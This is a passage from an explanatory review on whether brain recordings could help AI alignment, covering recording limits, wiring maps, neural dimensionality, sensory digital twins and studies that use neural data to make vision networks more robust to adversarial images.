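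Kaszás and colleagues measure the harm with the butcher number, the ratio of neurons destroyed to neurons recorded. It is roughly 190 to 290 for electrode grids implanted long-term in people, and 6 to 9 for Neuropixels probes in people. No device in their survey scored below 1.5. A device that destroys two neurons for each one it records can record at most a third of a brain's neurons. A nearly complete recording would need a ratio of a few hundredths.

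The most promising experiment in the review put 1,024 electrodes on 64 flexible shanks into about a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex and isolated 987 neurons. That is about 1% of the neurons there, or 5% to 10% of the active ones if most of the others were silent. The insertion destroyed at least 4% of the tissue. Using the same wires to insert 608 shanks would destroy about 38%.

Damage continues after the insertion. The brain's capillaries are so dense that no straight path avoids them all, so every added shank causes some bleeding. In one study, sixteen carbon fibres, each 7 micrometres thick, caused a measurable immune reaction and stretched nearby neurons. Kaszás and colleagues infer that thousands of such fibres would cause severe inflammation. This is the weakest step in their case, since nobody has inserted thousands of fibres that thin into one small volume, and they say that extrapolating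 from existing studies is difficult. They and Kleinfeld's group also differ most on this point. Kleinfeld's calculation shows that suitable needles could exist, but the evidence on tissue reactions makes it doubtful that a brain would work normally with enough of them inside.

Kaszás and colleagues would prefer to grow a connection into the brain rather than insert one. Engineered neurons could extend fibres into the cortex, connect to the cells there, and relay their activity to the surface, where it is easy to record. Researchers have kept such implants alive in mice, but they can't yet control which neurons the fibres connect to. Kaszás and colleagues think that learning to do this will probably take several decades.

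### Heat, power and data

A recording method also must not overheat the brain. Tissue can tolerate about 2 °C of warming for some hours. Marblestone and colleagues use this figure and the rate at which blood carries heat away to calculate that a mouse brain can absorb about 40 milliwatts, though they think the true limit is probably somewhat higher.

Two-photon microscopy at full speed would exceed it by a wide margin. Each neuron needs at least one laser pulse per frame, with an energy of about 0.1 nanojoules. For 10^8 neurons at 1,000 frames a second, that comes to

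10^8 × 1,000 × 0.1 nanojoules = 10 watts

or 250 times the limit. At two frames a second the same sum gives 20 milliwatts, which a mouse could tolerate, although it leaves out the extra power needed to reach deep neurons. Heat is therefore much less of a problem for slow calcium films than for recordings that catch every spike.

Neurons could instead make their own light, as fireflies do, so no laser would be needed. Marblestone and colleagues estimate that the light itself would add only a tenth of a milliwatt across the whole mouse brain. Producing it would use about a fifth of the energy a cell can generate. The estimate assumes an indicator that glows in the infrared in response to neural activity, which nobody had made at the time.

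With electrodes, the heat comes from the electronics. Amplifying the signals from 7.5 million channels inside the brain would take at least 500 milliwatts, more than ten times the limit, and real amplifiers need six to ten times that minimum. Marblestone and colleagues describe a wireless implant that used 2.5 microwatts per channel, which would come to 19 watts for 7.5 million channels. In principle, processing one bit per neuron every millisecond could take as little as 16 billionths of a watt. But electronics would have to become 100 to 1,000 times as efficient before anyone could scatter chips through a whole brain, and Marblestone and colleagues warned that the steady gains from shrinking transistors were already slowing.

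The chips would also need a power supply. *Distributed implantable microchips as wireless networks for neural sensing and stimulation* (Nurmikko, 2026) reviews implants made of separate silicon chips, each the size of a grain of sand, which have to receive their energy wirelessly through the skull or skin. Smaller chips would do less damage but collect less energy. A cell-sized chip running on 10 microwatts of light would need light about 300 times as intense as full sunlight to reach it. Kleinfeld's group considered a dense array of tiny radios and dismissed it as physically unworkable.

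The recorded data must also be sent out of the brain. Recording one bit per neuron per millisecond would produce 75 gigabits a second for a mouse, or 34 terabytes an hour, and about 39,000 terabytes an hour for a human. Compression would help, since a neuron that fires five times a second produces only about 45 bits of information a second, compared with the 1,000 bits recorded. Optical fibres can carry far more than the mouse's 75 gigabits a second. Radio is poorly suited to sending this much data from inside the brain because raising the data rate takes too much power. Marblestone and colleagues considered infrared light and ultrasound more promising.

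Recording for longer makes the problem worse. *Toward brain-wide lifetime electrophysiology at single-cell single-spike resolution in mammals* (Sheng, Le Floch and colleagues, 2026) sets out a roadmap for recording every spike in a mammal's brain throughout its life. Most of today's largest recordings last minutes or hours. The paper names scalability, long-term compatibility with living tissue, implantation and data handling as the fundamental challenges. Recording a mouse that lives for two years would produce roughly 600,000 terabytes of data before compression, and the implant would have to stay in place as the brain grows.

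These limits don't all apply to the same method, so together they don't prove that whole-brain recording is impossible. But they make the table's electrode estimates look optimistic beyond the cortex, even though those estimates are already 72 years or more. The ten-year imaging estimate for a mouse seems unlikely to hold unless someone finds a way to see through several millimetres of tissue. For a human brain, the trend lines are close to meaningless, because no existing method would reach whole-brain recording just by improving at its past rate.

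### Mapping the wiring of a dead brain

Researchers in connectomics, the field that maps a brain's wiring, avoid these limits by working on dead tissue. They preserve the brain chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick, and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software then traces each neuron's branches from slice to slice and finds the synapses. The images need very fine resolution because mouse cortex contains about a billion synapses per cubic millimetre.

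Depth doesn't limit wiring maps, because the microscope looks at one thin slice at a time. Heat and bleeding aren't a concern either, because the animal is already dead. Above all, the tissue doesn't change, so researchers can take months over a task that a recording has to complete every millisecond, and they can divide the slices among as many microscopes as they can afford. Progress in wiring maps therefore depends on money much as training compute does, which isn't true of the number of neurons recorded at once.

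Complete wiring maps already exist for small animals. Biologists published the roundworm's in 1986, and an international team published one of an adult fruit fly's brain in 2024. Researchers have mapped only fragments of mammal brains. In 2025 the MICrONS consortium released a map of about a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, containing some 200,000 cells and half a billion synapses. A whole mouse brain is about 420 times that volume, and a human brain about 1.2 million times.

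A wiring map shows which neurons could influence one another, and the size of a synapse gives some idea of its strength, but the map doesn't show when any neuron spiked. It captures the wiring only at the moment of death, so it can't show how connections change as an animal learns. It also leaves out most of the chemical signals that travel outside synapses, which is one reason signals in the roundworm often don't follow its wiring diagram.

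Combining the two methods in one animal recovers some of what is missing. The MICrONS researchers filmed about 75,000 neurons in a living mouse as it watched videos, then mapped the same piece of cortex so they could compare the neurons' activity with their connections. But the filming was subject to all the limits of working with living tissue, and it still can't reach most of a mouse's brain.

Kording's idea of a molecular ticker tape would also recover a record of neural activity from dead tissue. Each neuron would contain an enzyme that copies DNA and makes more mistakes when the cell is active, so the errors along the strand would record its activity over time. Researchers would read the strands after the animal's death, without having to get wires or light through the brain. Marblestone and colleagues found that this appears to fit within the physical limits on energy and space, although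 nobody had yet made it work in neurons. Timing is the hardest part because the enzymes run at irregular speeds. Without a shared time stamp, the records from different neurons would drift out of alignment by far more than the length of a spike.

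## How many neurons alignment research would need

People who argue that recordings will come too late assume that useful findings need far larger recordings than any that exist, but they don't say how many neurons would be enough. A single number would mean little, because the need varies so much between proposals. Mineault and colleagues assess eight ways neuroscience could make AI safer, but they rarely specify how many neurons each one needs, so the last column below is inferred from the data they describe.

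| Proposal | Recordings it needs | Would recording more neurons at once help? |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the robustness of the senses, using digital twins | hours of responses to images, films or sounds, pooled from many animals | a little, by saving time |
| Model whole animals from their activity and behaviour | activity from across the brain in animals that move freely | yes, though researchers can combine partial recordings |
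| Build biophysically detailed models of brains | a wiring map, plus measurements from many types of cell | yes, but other data matter as much |
| Fine-tune AI on brain data | tens to hundreds of hours from a few people | a little |
| Infer the brain's reward functions | particular deep regions, during varied behaviour | somewhat, if the neurons are in the right places |
| Build better models of human reasoning | mostly behaviour | no |
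| Train AI on an evolutionary curriculum | none | no |
| Use neuroscience methods to interpret AI | none | no |

The last three could go ahead without any new neural recordings. Models of human reasoning rely mainly on behavioral experiments. An evolutionary curriculum trains AI on a series of tasks that follow the stages of animal evolution. Interpretability researchers can apply neuroscientists' existing methods to artificial networks.

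Fine-tuning here means training an existing AI model further so that its internal activity resembles a person's. The alternative to brain data is behaviour, which is much cheaper to collect. Mineault and colleagues compare the two by information rate. Speech carries about 39 bits a second, and one estimate puts the limit for many other kinds of behaviour at 10. Electrodes in the cortex have decoded speech at 13 bits a second, and functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) has decoded text at 7, although each point in an fMRI scan averages the activity of tens of thousands of neurons. These decoding rates measure how fast a decoder can read a known message, so they may miss the main attraction of brain data, which is information about motives that don't show in behaviour. The obstacles Mineault and colleagues identify are noise, cost and the number of hours a person can spend in the scanner.

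Models of whole animals need much more data. Such a model learns to predict an animal's next neural activity and movements from its previous ones, and then controls a simulated body. No laboratory can record a whole mammal's brain, so modellers would have to combine many partial recordings. In 2024, public archives held about 3.3 million neuron-hours of single-neuron recordings from animals. A laboratory that recorded 1,139 neurons (the average in the 2026 mouse experiment with two probes) for an hour every day would match that total in eight years, and ten laboratories would match it in under ten months. The pooled data could grow quickly even if the number of neurons recorded at once did not rise.

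Biophysically detailed models, which include whole-brain emulations, come closest to fitting the premise, but even they might not need a complete recording. Mineault and colleagues consider it impractical or impossible to measure the physiology of every cell in a brain, and expect modellers to infer most of it from the wiring and from samples of each cell type. A complete recording also might not be enough. Zanichelli and colleagues write that passive recordings often can't determine a model's parameters, because different settings can produce the same activity. Experimenters have to stimulate or silence chosen neurons to tell the settings apart.

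### Why a sample may stand for the whole

Neurons in a circuit influence one another, so their activity doesn't vary independently. If the activity of two neurons always rises and falls together, one variable describes both. Dimensionality is the number of independent patterns needed to describe a group's activity. The Simons Foundation's *The Dimension Question* gives the example of 100 neurons whose activity can be described accurately with 20 patterns. If those 20 patterns also describe the rest of the circuit, recording 80 neurons gives much the same picture as recording 200, however many neurons the circuit has.

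Byron Yu of Carnegie Mellon University and his colleagues tested this on 80 neurons in the visual cortex of monkeys. Subsets of the data gave similar dimensions to the full set. The group then simulated a larger network that behaved like the real one, and concluded that 80 neurons and 1,200 trials were enough to find the most prominent patterns in spontaneous activity. Yu cautioned that more patterns might still appear with 10,000 real neurons.

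Mineault and colleagues measured how the number of dimensions grows in six sets of recordings from roundworms, zebrafish and mice. They split the neurons into two groups and counted the patterns that the groups reliably shared, checking each pattern on stretches of time they had set aside. In every species the count roughly followed a power law:

dimensions ∝ neurons^β

The exponent β ranged from 0.5 in a zebrafish recording to 0.91 in a mouse recording. Suppose that 1,000 neurons show 100 dimensions. With 2,000 neurons the count would rise to

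100 × 2^0.5 = 141, or 100 × 2^0.91 = 188

compared with 200 if every neuron added as much as the last. Doubling the number of dimensions takes four times as many neurons at the lower exponent and 2.1 times as many at the higher one. For electrodes, whose counts double every 5.2 years, the wait would be about ten years or about six.

Whole-brain activity has an estimated 30 or so dimensions in *C. elegans*, a tenth of its neuron count, and hundreds in larval zebrafish. Extrapolations for mice range from 10,000 to a million. Mineault and colleagues suspect that this hundredfold range comes from comparing spontaneous activity with responses to images. A recording can't show more dimensions than it has neurons, so finding all of a mouse's dimensions would take at least 10,000 neurons on the low estimate and a million on the high one. Calcium imaging has recorded a million neurons, but electrodes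 have not reached 10,000.

In practice, alignment research would need to record more neurons than the minimum. If the power laws hold for all 70 million neurons in a mouse's brain, recording a million of them would capture only 12% of the dimensions of its neural activity with an exponent of 0.5, and 2% with an exponent of 0.91.

### Strong patterns and faint ones

Those percentages count every pattern equally, but some patterns account for far more of the activity than others. Alipasha Vaziri's laboratory, which built the light beads microscope, found that dimensionality kept growing as the team recorded more neurons, up to a million, with no sign of a limit. Half of the variation, however, lay in sixteen dimensions, all related to the mouse's behaviour. In Rockefeller University's *Innovative microscopy tech answers fundamental questions*, Vaziri suggests that earlier estimates may have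 been lower because they used recordings of too few neurons.

Dahmen, Recanatesi and colleagues (2026), in *Strong and localized recurrence controls the dimensionality of neural activity*, reach a different result with a different measure. The participation ratio weights each pattern by how much of the variation it explains, so thousands of faint patterns barely affect it. For N neurons it equals

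D = N / (1 + v² + (N − 1)(m² + s²))

where v describes how unequal the neurons' own variability is, m is the average covariance between pairs of neurons, and s is how widely those covariances spread around their average, all relative to the average variance of a single neuron. As N grows, D approaches a ceiling of 1 / (m² + s²). With made-up values of v² = 1 and m² + s² = 0.005, the ceiling is 200. Then 275 neurons give a D of 82, 10,000 neurons give 192, and a million give 200.

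Dahmen and colleagues extrapolate that the participation ratio in the mouse visual cortex levels off by a few thousand neurons, though they recorded at most 520 there at once. They checked the method on calcium imaging of the frontal cortex, where predictions from random samples of 275 neurons agreed well with the measured values for up to 10,000 neurons. *The geometry and dimensionality of brain-wide activity* also derives a limit mathematically, and its discussion gives much weight to differences in method when comparing this result with that of Vaziri's group.

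Very small recordings can't show by themselves whether dimensionality reaches a ceiling. Mazzucato, Fontanini and La Camera (2016), in *Stimuli Reduce the Dimensionality of Cortical Activity*, found that dimensionality in the taste cortex of rats grew linearly with the number of neurons. But the formula above predicts nearly linear growth for any small N, whether or not a ceiling comes later.

Recording a few thousand neurons, perhaps a few hundred, can reveal the strong patterns of activity in a patch of cortex, but no recording so far has revealed all the faint ones. It's unclear whether the faint patterns matter for anything alignment researchers would want to copy. They could encode rarely used knowledge, or they could matter little.

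Short recordings also hide dimensions. In *Random neural networks match observed dimensionality of neural population recordings* (2026), Zhao, Pasek and Nemenman note that activity in the cortex typically takes about a tenth of a second to change substantially, while a reaching movement lasts about one second. A single reach therefore gives roughly ten independent snapshots, which can't reveal many more than ten dimensions, even with 100,000 neurons recorded. Once they allowed for this, a model with random wiring matched the dimensionality measured in monkeys' motor cortex. Low dimensionality is therefore weak evidence that the brain has a simple organisation. Zhao and colleagues recommend comparing activity across different behaviours, which requires more varied experiments.

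### The complexity of the task

*On simplicity and complexity in the brave new world of large-scale neuroscience* (Gao and Ganguli, 2015) takes the slow growth of electrode counts as given and examines what researchers can learn from small samples of neurons in the meantime.

Their answer depends on what the animal is doing. They define a measure of task complexity that counts, roughly, how many distinct patterns of neural activity the task could produce. Suppose a monkey reaches in any direction for one second, and the activity changes substantially every tenth of a second and every 45 degrees. The complexity is about 10 × 8 = 80. The activity, averaged over repeated reaches, can't have many more than 80 dimensions, whether the experimenter records 100 neurons or 100,000. *Interpreting neural computations by examining intrinsic and embedding dimensionality of neural activity* (2021) observes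 that recorded neurons usually far outnumber the variables that matter for the task, so their signals are highly redundant.

To recover the shape of the activity with a given accuracy, the experimenter needs a number of neurons proportional to

K × log(task complexity)

where K is the number of quantities that vary in the task, here direction and time. The size of the circuit doesn't appear. If finer distinctions raised the complexity from 80 to 6,400 and K stayed at 2, the number of neurons would only double. According to the Simons Foundation, Ganguli's group tested the theory on 109 neurons recorded as a monkey reached for a target, and the accuracy of the analysis matched the prediction.

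Under this formula, rich behaviour requires many more neurons. Each new quantity multiplies the complexity, so the logarithm grows in proportion to K, and the number of neurons grows with K². If 100 neurons are enough for a task with two quantities, a task with 20 similar ones needs about 10,000. Imaging can record that many, but it is roughly nine times what two Neuropixels probes record in a mouse. Nobody knows how many such quantities cooperation or fairness involves, but 200 would require a million neurons by the same calculation.

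Experimenters can make up for some missing neurons with more trials. For single trials, Gao and Ganguli find that accurate analysis requires, roughly,

signal-to-noise ratio × √(neurons × trials) > dimensions

provided that the neurons and the trials each outnumber the dimensions. With 20 dimensions and a ratio of 0.1, the product of neurons and trials has to exceed 40,000. Slightly more than 200 neurons and 200 trials would do, and so would 50 neurons and a little over 800 trials.

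All of this assumes that the activity of interest is spread fairly evenly over the neurons, so that any sample includes some of it, which isn't always true. Urai and colleagues describe an experiment on about 150 neurons of a leech, in which stimulating one cell could bias the animal towards crawling instead of swimming. A random sample of ten neurons would have missed that cell 14 times out of 15.

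Experiments on more demanding tasks do find more dimensions. Researchers who recorded 10,000 neurons in mice looking at thousands of natural scenes estimated that about 1,000 dimensions were needed to explain 95% of the response to the images. The standard account of the visual cortex, in which neurons respond to simple properties such as the angle of an edge, provides about 30. *Characterizing the nonlinear structure of shared variability in cortical neuron populations* (2019) found that the prefrontal cortex, which is active in decisions, needed many more dimensions than the primary visual cortex. But the animals were awake and doing a task in the prefrontal experiment and anaesthetised in the visual one, so the difference may not come from the regions themselves.

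### Digital twins of the senses

The best evidence about data needs comes from digital twins, because researchers can measure how a twin improves as they add recordings. A sensory digital twin takes an image or a sound and predicts how strongly each neuron will respond. Researchers hope to analyze the twin's inner workings to find out why animals' senses cope with distortions that cause AI to make errors. The twin's core, a network that all the neurons share, turns the input into a set of features. Each neuron has its own readout, a set of weights that determines how much each feature drives it.

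Mineault and colleagues gathered results from ten studies of the visual cortex and found that accuracy follows an S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of recording time. They measure accuracy as the share of a neuron's responses that a perfect model could explain, leaving out random noise. With simulations and data from one of the studies, they separated the two parts of the model:

accuracy = C × σ(a log t + b log C + c)

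Here t is the recording time, σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1, and a, b and c are constants fitted to the data. C is the highest accuracy possible with the core. If C is 0.6, recording from a neuron for longer cannot raise its accuracy above 60%.

The core improves with data too, along a similar curve in which the recording time multiplied by the number of neurons takes the place of t. But it improves far more slowly. The constant that multiplies the logarithm is 0.15 for the core and 1.13 for the readout. To move as far along its curve as the readout does with twice the data, the core needs

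2^(1.13 / 0.15) ≈ 185 times

as much. The constants come from a single study of mice, so the figure is rough, but the core plainly needs most of the data.

Data for the core can come from different animals on different days. In one experiment that Mineault and colleagues describe, researchers trained a core on about 66,000 neurons from eight mice. With that core, 16 minutes of recording from a new mouse gave predictions as good as 76 minutes would have without it.

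Reaching 80% accuracy would take an estimated 3 hours of recording in macaque primary visual cortex, 8 hours in mouse primary visual cortex, and 26 hours in V4, a later macaque visual area. A single Neuropixels session lasts at most three or four hours. Mineault and colleagues tentatively conclude that, with a good shared core, two to three hours in one session should be enough for visual areas in mice and macaques, though higher areas may need longer.

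This proposal doesn't seem to need far larger recordings. The readouts are fitted one neuron at a time, so the neurons don't have to be recorded together. It is less clear how useful 80% accuracy would be. Nearly all the studies used natural images and tested the models on images much like those in the training data. Alignment researchers care most about unfamiliar inputs, and a twin that predicts well on ordinary photographs could still fail on those.

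### What larger datasets have added

The largest test so far is the 2026 mouse model by Willeke and colleagues, which covers 2.3 million neurons. They trained the same five-million-parameter model on 8 recording sessions and on 323, and measured the correlation between predicted and actual values. A perfect prediction would score 1, but neural noise makes that impossible for single responses.

| What the model predicted | 8 sessions | 323 sessions |
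|---|---|---|
| Neurons' next second, from their previous second | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| The same, with the video the mouse was watching | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| Neurons' activity, from 256 others recorded at the same time | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| The same, with the video | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| The mouse's gaze, pupil size and running speed | 0.59 | 0.69 |

Training on forty times as many sessions raised the scores by 0.03 to 0.10. An 80-million-parameter model trained on all the sessions did somewhat better, reaching 0.77 for behaviour. Willeke and colleagues say that 60,000 neurons from eight mice already give strong predictions, probably because neurons carry much of the same information.

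In the third row, the model used a sample of 256 neurons to predict the activity of thousands of others about as well as it could from the others' own recent activity, or slightly better. Its predictions also improved smoothly as it was given more neurons recorded at the same moment, so simultaneous recording adds information that pooled data can't.

Other recent work suggests the variety of recordings matters more than their volume. Willeke and colleagues cite two 2025 studies, one of mice and one of monkeys and humans, in which differences between recording sessions limited how much extra data helped. *BrainWideBench* (2026), a set of tests for models of brain activity, also calls differences between sessions and between animals a critical complication. The small gains *iBrain* made from longer recordings also suggest that variety matters more. If so, a laboratory that wants a better model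 should record new animals in new situations before it buys a bigger microscope.

### Whether more neurons would bring understanding

A model can predict activity without anyone understanding how the brain produces it. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording examined this problem in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017). They simulated the 6502, a chip with about 3,500 transistors used in early home computers and game consoles, while it ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They had the complete wiring diagram and the state of every transistor at every moment, and they analysed the chip with standard neuroscience methods.

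When Jonas and Kording disabled the chip's transistors one at a time, some were necessary for only one of the games. Each of these transistors does a simple operation that happens to matter in that game, so it would be misleading to call one a "Donkey Kong transistor", as a neuroscientist might. Other methods detected real regularities, such as the chip's clock signal, but didn't show how the chip processes information. Jonas and Kording concluded that they were limited by their methods rather than by the amount of data.

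The chip is a harsh test because engineers designed it with little redundancy. Losing a single transistor can stop it from working, whereas a brain usually survives the loss of a neuron. Methods that average over many similar cells may therefore work better on brains than on the chip. Still, the study shows that complete coverage isn't enough by itself.

Artificial neural networks are a closer comparison, since they learn from experience and spread their work over many units. Gao and Ganguli pointed out in 2015 that researchers could measure everything in such a network, including its whole training history, but still did not meaningfully understand how it worked. Mineault and colleagues call AI interpretability "an ideal neuroscience" because of this complete access. By 2024, interpretability researchers could split a language model's activity into features that people recognise. In one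 demonstration, they strengthened a single feature and made the model Claude keep returning to the Golden Gate Bridge. This progress depended on being able to intervene freely as well as read every unit, and it is still partial. Willeke and colleagues wrote in 2026 that large models like theirs remain difficult to interpret, which limits what biologists can learn from them. An alignment researcher who builds a good digital twin may therefore still have an opaque network to interpret, though one that is far easier to experiment on than a brain.

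Urai and colleagues call for new theory because large recordings have produced findings that existing theories don't explain. In one survey of mice, only about 18% of neurons in the primary visual cortex responded to a standard visual pattern. Many neurons there follow the animal's movements, including fidgets unrelated to the task, and it took large recordings to show how widespread this was. Once researchers know what to look for, though, they can often go back to recording fewer neurons, and Urai and colleagues give several examples.

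An essay in The Transmitter disagrees, citing the AI researcher Rich Sutton. He argued that general methods with enough computing power eventually beat methods built on human insight, and that the contents of minds are too complex for simple theories. On this view, neuroscientists should pool their data, much of which sits unshared on laboratory hard drives, and train large models on it.

Which side is right depends on what alignment researchers want. A component that sees as robustly as an animal does might be useful even if nobody could explain it. But someone has to understand human motives to decide which to copy and which to leave out, and more data of the present kind may not help much with understanding them. Mineault and colleagues report that scores for how closely AI vision models match brain recordings have stayed flat for six years. In language, a model trained to predict the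 next word and one trained to translate German into English matched the brain equally well, so researchers couldn't tell from the match which goal, if either, the brain pursues. Mineault and colleagues recommend experiments designed to distinguish between such theories.

### Values and social motives

Most of the evidence above comes from the cortex, much of it from the visual cortex of mice. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that human motives come ultimately from the inborn part of the brain that sets rewards for the part that learns. He places this inborn part mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem, and estimates that about 96% of the brain learns from scratch during a lifetime. He wants researchers to work out the circuits behind social and moral instincts, edit them, and build something similar into AI.

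The imaging records don't cover these regions, because the hypothalamus lies at the base of the brain, far deeper than those microscopes can reach. Electrodes can reach it, so the relevant doubling time is the longer one for electrode recordings, about five years. According to Urai and colleagues, the pooled mouse study by Steinmetz and colleagues found plentiful signals related to the animals' choices in deep structures that earlier research on decisions had overlooked.

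The case for small samples may also be weaker in these regions. It relies on neurons repeating one another's information, but Mineault and colleagues note that most of the brain's genetic variety of cell types lies below the cortex. If a rare type of cell controls a particular drive, experimenters have to find that type, and recording ten times as many of its neighbours won't help. Recording a few dozen targeted cells might be more useful than recording 10,000 without targeting.

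Research on songbirds shows how much targeted recordings can reveal. A young bird memorises its tutor's song and practises until its own song matches. Neurons that release dopamine, a chemical involved in learning from reward, fire in bursts when the bird sings better than expected and fall quiet when it sings worse. Researchers traced this signal back to the brain areas that hold the memory of the tutor's song, showing how a brain can turn something learned from others into a reward.

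Nothing comparable exists for most human motives. Mineault and colleagues describe the rewards for food as fairly well mapped, but those behind affection, parental care and social recognition as poorly understood. Rewards also weaken as an animal's needs are met and change over its lifetime, so findings from one state may not hold in another. Researchers would have to record the same cells deep in the brain through hunger, company, isolation and parenthood, in animals free to interact, and very few large recording studies have done anything similar.

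## What brain recordings have added to AI safety so far

Most attempts to make AI safer with brain recordings have dealt with vision, where a change too small for a person to notice can make an artificial network mislabel a photograph it had labeled correctly. Researchers call the altered photograph an adversarial example. An attacker creates one by searching for the smallest change to the pixels that makes the network switch to a wrong label.

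The standard defence against images altered to fool a neural network is adversarial training, which needs no brain data. Developers create such images while training the network and teach it the right label for each one. People cope with these alterations without such training, so some researchers have tried to make networks harder to fool by having them represent images more as a brain does.

### Training a network to match neurons

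Li, Brendel and colleagues (2019) tried this with mice in *Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines*. While the mice looked at 5,100 greyscale photographs, they used two-photon imaging to record about 8,000 neurons at once in the primary visual cortex (V1), the first part of the cortex to process images.

Each photograph produced a list of responses, one per neuron. Li and colleagues gave unreliable neurons less weight, subtracted the average response to all photographs, and scaled each list to a length of 1. The similarity of photographs i and j is then

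S = e_i · e_j

where e_i and e_j are the two scaled lists. A value of 1 means that the neurons responded to both in the same pattern, and 0 means that the patterns were unrelated. The same calculation works for the units of an artificial network, so the team could train a network to reduce two errors at once:

total error = classification error + α × [arctanh(S_network) − arctanh(S_mouse)]²

The constant α sets how much the matching counts, and arctanh stretches out differences between values close to 1 or −1. If a pair of photographs has a similarity of 0.6 in the mouse and 0.2 in the network, arctanh converts these to 0.69 and 0.20, and the penalty before multiplying by α is (0.69 − 0.20)², or 0.24. The network only has to treat two images as alike when the mouse's visual cortex does, without copying any particular neuron.

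The recordings needed cleaning because a neuron responds differently each time the animal sees the same image, and the mice saw most of the photographs only once. Li and colleagues therefore used the recordings to train a simple digital twin, a model that predicts the neurons' responses, and matched the network to those predictions. At the highest level of random noise they tested, the matched network classified about 50% of images correctly, compared with about 20% for an ordinary network. Matching the network to the raw recordings did not give the same improvement.

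The gain against adversarial attacks was smaller. A typical attack had to change pixels by up to 0.0025 to fool the ordinary network, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Matching raised this to 0.0034, but matching the network to a scrambled table of similarities raised it to 0.0030, so more than half of the gain didn't depend on what the neurons had responded to. Adversarial training reached 0.029, over eight times as much as the matched network, though it does worse against kinds of attack that it wasn't trained on.

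Later studies used macaques, whose vision is more like ours, and recorded far fewer neurons. In *Towards robust vision by multi-task learning on monkey visual cortex*, Safarani, Nix and colleagues (2021) recorded 458 neurons in V1 over 32 sessions, an average of about 14 per session. They trained a network to classify images and also to predict how the neurons would respond to them. The two tasks shared the network's early layers, which had to learn features that suited both. The network became more robust to 9 of 14 kinds of distortion, including noise and blur but not weather effects, although it had never seen a distorted image in training. When the team shuffled the neurons' responses among the images, the benefit disappeared.

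Joel Dapello and colleagues ran two more macaque studies, which Mineault and colleagues summarise. In the later one, they matched a network to 188 neurons in the inferior temporal (IT) cortex, a later visual area that helps recognise objects. Accuracy under attack rose by 13 to 21 percentage points on images like those the monkeys had seen, and by 10 to 11 points on images from another collection. In the earlier study, which used recordings of 102 neurons in V1, they reported gains of up to 37 points from replacing a network's first layers with a fixed imitation of V1. Dapello's team designed this imitation by hand and did not train it on neural data, as Safarani and colleagues point out, so the largest gain came mostly from what neuroscientists already knew about V1.

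| Study | Neurons | Test | Gain in accuracy over an undefended network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, 2019 | about 8,000, mouse V1 | random noise | up to 22.5 points |
| Dapello and colleagues, 2020 | 102, macaque V1 | adversarial attacks | 18 to 37 points |
| Safarani and colleagues, 2021 | 458, macaque V1 | 14 kinds of distortion | about 9% |
| Dapello and colleagues, 2022 | 188, macaque IT | adversarial attacks | 10 to 21 points |

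The figures in the last column come from Mineault and colleagues. The tests differ too much to rank the methods, but the gains clearly don't follow the number of neurons.

### Getting the same robustness without recordings

Li and colleagues hoped that understanding why matching helps would make the recordings unnecessary. Attias, Pehlevan and Obeid (2024), in *Pixel-Based Similarities as an Alternative to Neural Data*, came close to this for the mouse experiment. They found that the similarities from mouse V1 correlated strongly (0.83) with a much simpler measure of how alike two images are pixel by pixel. So they kept the training method but replaced the mouse data with pixel similarities. Pairs with a pixel similarity above 0.8 counted as the same, pairs below −0.8 as opposites, and all others as unrelated. The resulting networks were about as robust to random noise and to one strong type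 of adversarial attack as those matched to mice, but both versions failed against another type of attack.

The pixel-trained networks relied more on the coarse patterns in an image and less on fine detail, which made them less sensitive to small changes in individual pixels. Matching networks to neurons may do more than shift them toward coarse patterns. Safarani and colleagues found that simply filtering out fine detail didn't fully explain their network's behaviour. *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (2026) likewise treats the robustness of brain-guided networks as separate from their preference for coarse or fine detail.

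Electroencephalography (EEG), a cheaper method that records the combined activity of many neurons through electrodes on the scalp, also has some effect. In *Limited but consistent gains in adversarial robustness by co-training object recognition models*, Guo, Choksi and colleagues (2024) trained networks to classify images and to predict the EEG of ten people who had looked at those images. Across 720 networks, those that predicted the EEG better also tended to resist adversarial attacks better, with correlations of 0.53 to 0.61. The gains were modest, and training on shuffled or random signals also produced some of them. Real EEG worked best in the most robust design, so the content of the signal seems to matter somewhat.

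However, more robust networks aren't always more similar to the brain. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) found that nine adversarially trained networks were no more similar to neurons in two of the macaque's later visual areas than ordinary networks were. *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust* (2022) suggests that such networks may match the corresponding neurons in robustness. If so, copying those neurons more faithfully would add little robustness, and people's resistance to adversarial examples presumably depends on other parts of the brain.

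### A simulation with a perfect recording

Brain recordings are always noisy, so Mineault and colleagues simulated the experiment with an artificial network in place of the brain. They trained a small network to be robust, using adversarial training on plentiful data, and then used it as a teacher. Some student networks learned only from the teacher's labels, while others also had to match its internal activity in three layers, much as Li and colleagues had matched a network to brain activity in mice. The matching used only unaltered examples.

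With the smallest training set, the students' accuracy under attack was:

| Training | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Labels only | 45% |
| Labels and the teacher's activity | 62% |
| Adversarial training | 68% |

Matching the teacher's activity closed about three quarters of the gap between an undefended student and an adversarially trained one. The activity evidently carries information about how to be robust, which a student can learn without being trained on attacks. But students that had adversarial training gained at most one percentage point from also matching the activity. Mineault and colleagues estimate that developers could get a similar improvement by roughly doubling the compute they use for adversarial training.

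The team repeated the simulation with CIFAR-10, the set of small photographs that Li and colleagues had used, and added noise to the teacher's activity. As the noise increased, the benefit of matching shrank and then vanished.

In most respects this simulation favours brain data, since the teacher is an artificial network that can supply unlimited examples. But it is unfair to brain data in one respect, because the teacher's robustness came from adversarial training and it could teach the students little that they couldn't learn the same way. A brain might be robust for other reasons. Mineault and colleagues recommend recording how neurons respond to adversarial images, because the earlier experiments had used only responses to ordinary ones. They also recommend comparing brain-matched networks with the best existing defences, which most of the published studies had not done.

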